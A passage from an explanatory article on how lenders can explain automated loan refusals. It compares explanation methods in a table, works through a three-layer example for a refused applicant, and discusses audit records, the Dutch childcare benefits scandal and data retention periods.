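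It also needs staff with enough time. In its cost estimate for section 37a, the government assumes 20,000 challenges a year and 15 minutes for each, including finding the data and writing the reply. Fifteen minutes may be enough to correct a wrong date, but it is hardly enough to reconsider a disputed debt.

Prajescu and Confalonieri favour a more formal dialogue, in which a computer represents the arguments on each side and a rule about which one takes priority. In the applicant's case, one argument would be that a default counts against approval, and the other that a default recorded by mistake does not count. The second takes priority, so a bank statement proving that she paid on time would defeat the lender's reason. Such a system shows her what to challenge, which a table of points does not. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that researchers still have to test the approach in real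 legal settings.

### Which method serves which purpose?

| Method | Understanding | Contesting | Improving her position | Finding discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Good if the short reason comes with the refusal | Good, because she can check every item | Good if the lender has tested its advice | Possible if an authority examines the record |
| Scorecard | Good, though she has to do the sums | Good, because she can recalculate the score | Good, since each row shows what a change is worth | Exposes forbidden inputs, but not effects on groups |
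| Counterfactual | Good for one comparison | Useful only if the error is in a factor it names | Best, provided she can make the change | Poor |
| Groups and thresholds | Good if the groups make sense to her | Weak, because single entries disappear | Fair | Poor |
| Dialogue | Potentially the best | Good if the staff can change the decision | Good | Weak, because she has to ask about the right factor |

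Layered explanations do well in this comparison largely because they can include the other methods. The lender can put a counterfactual in the letter, organise the full list like a scorecard and answer questions about both.

### What the applicant would receive

The first layer is a letter, which the lender would send with the refusal:

> We refused your loan because you have two payment defaults on file, and either one was enough for a refusal. You would have got the loan if neither had been on file.

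The second layer is a table, available on request. It has to include the cutoff of 550 and the reference case, here an applicant with no defaults and a long credit history, who scores 600.

| Item on file | Points lost compared with the reference case | Score and outcome if this alone were different |
|---|---|---|
| Both payment defaults together | 100 | 580, approval |
| Either default by itself | No separate figure, because the two overlap | 480, refusal |
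| Short credit history | 20 | 500, refusal |
| Address | 0, because the model does not use it | 480, refusal |

The lender could split the 100 points equally, as the Shapley values do, but the figure for the pair is exact and less likely to mislead her. The list should show the company that reported each default and the date, so that she can spot a mistake.

The third layer is the record that the lender keeps for an authority or court. It should contain:

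- the version of the model and every value it received about her
- the points for every possible answer, the cutoff and the reasons for choosing it
- the test runs that support the letter
- approval rates for different groups, and any factors known to stand in for a protected trait

An authority could use this record to rerun her file and check each sentence of the letter. If the lender used an opaque model, the authority could still repeat the tests, but the record would not show the model's inner workings.

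The last item matters because even a perfect explanation of one person's decision can't reveal a pattern across thousands of people. Prajescu and Confalonieri recall the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. No family could have worked this out from its own file. The applicant should therefore be able to ask the authority to examine the record without first proving that something is wrong.

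The record must also be kept long enough for someone to use it. Germany's one-year storage period improves on the practice of companies that deleted such information sooner, but it is short for a dispute. The Austrian mail-order customer asked for his data two years after the company had looked up his score. Under the German rule, the agency could by then have deleted everything it needed to answer him.
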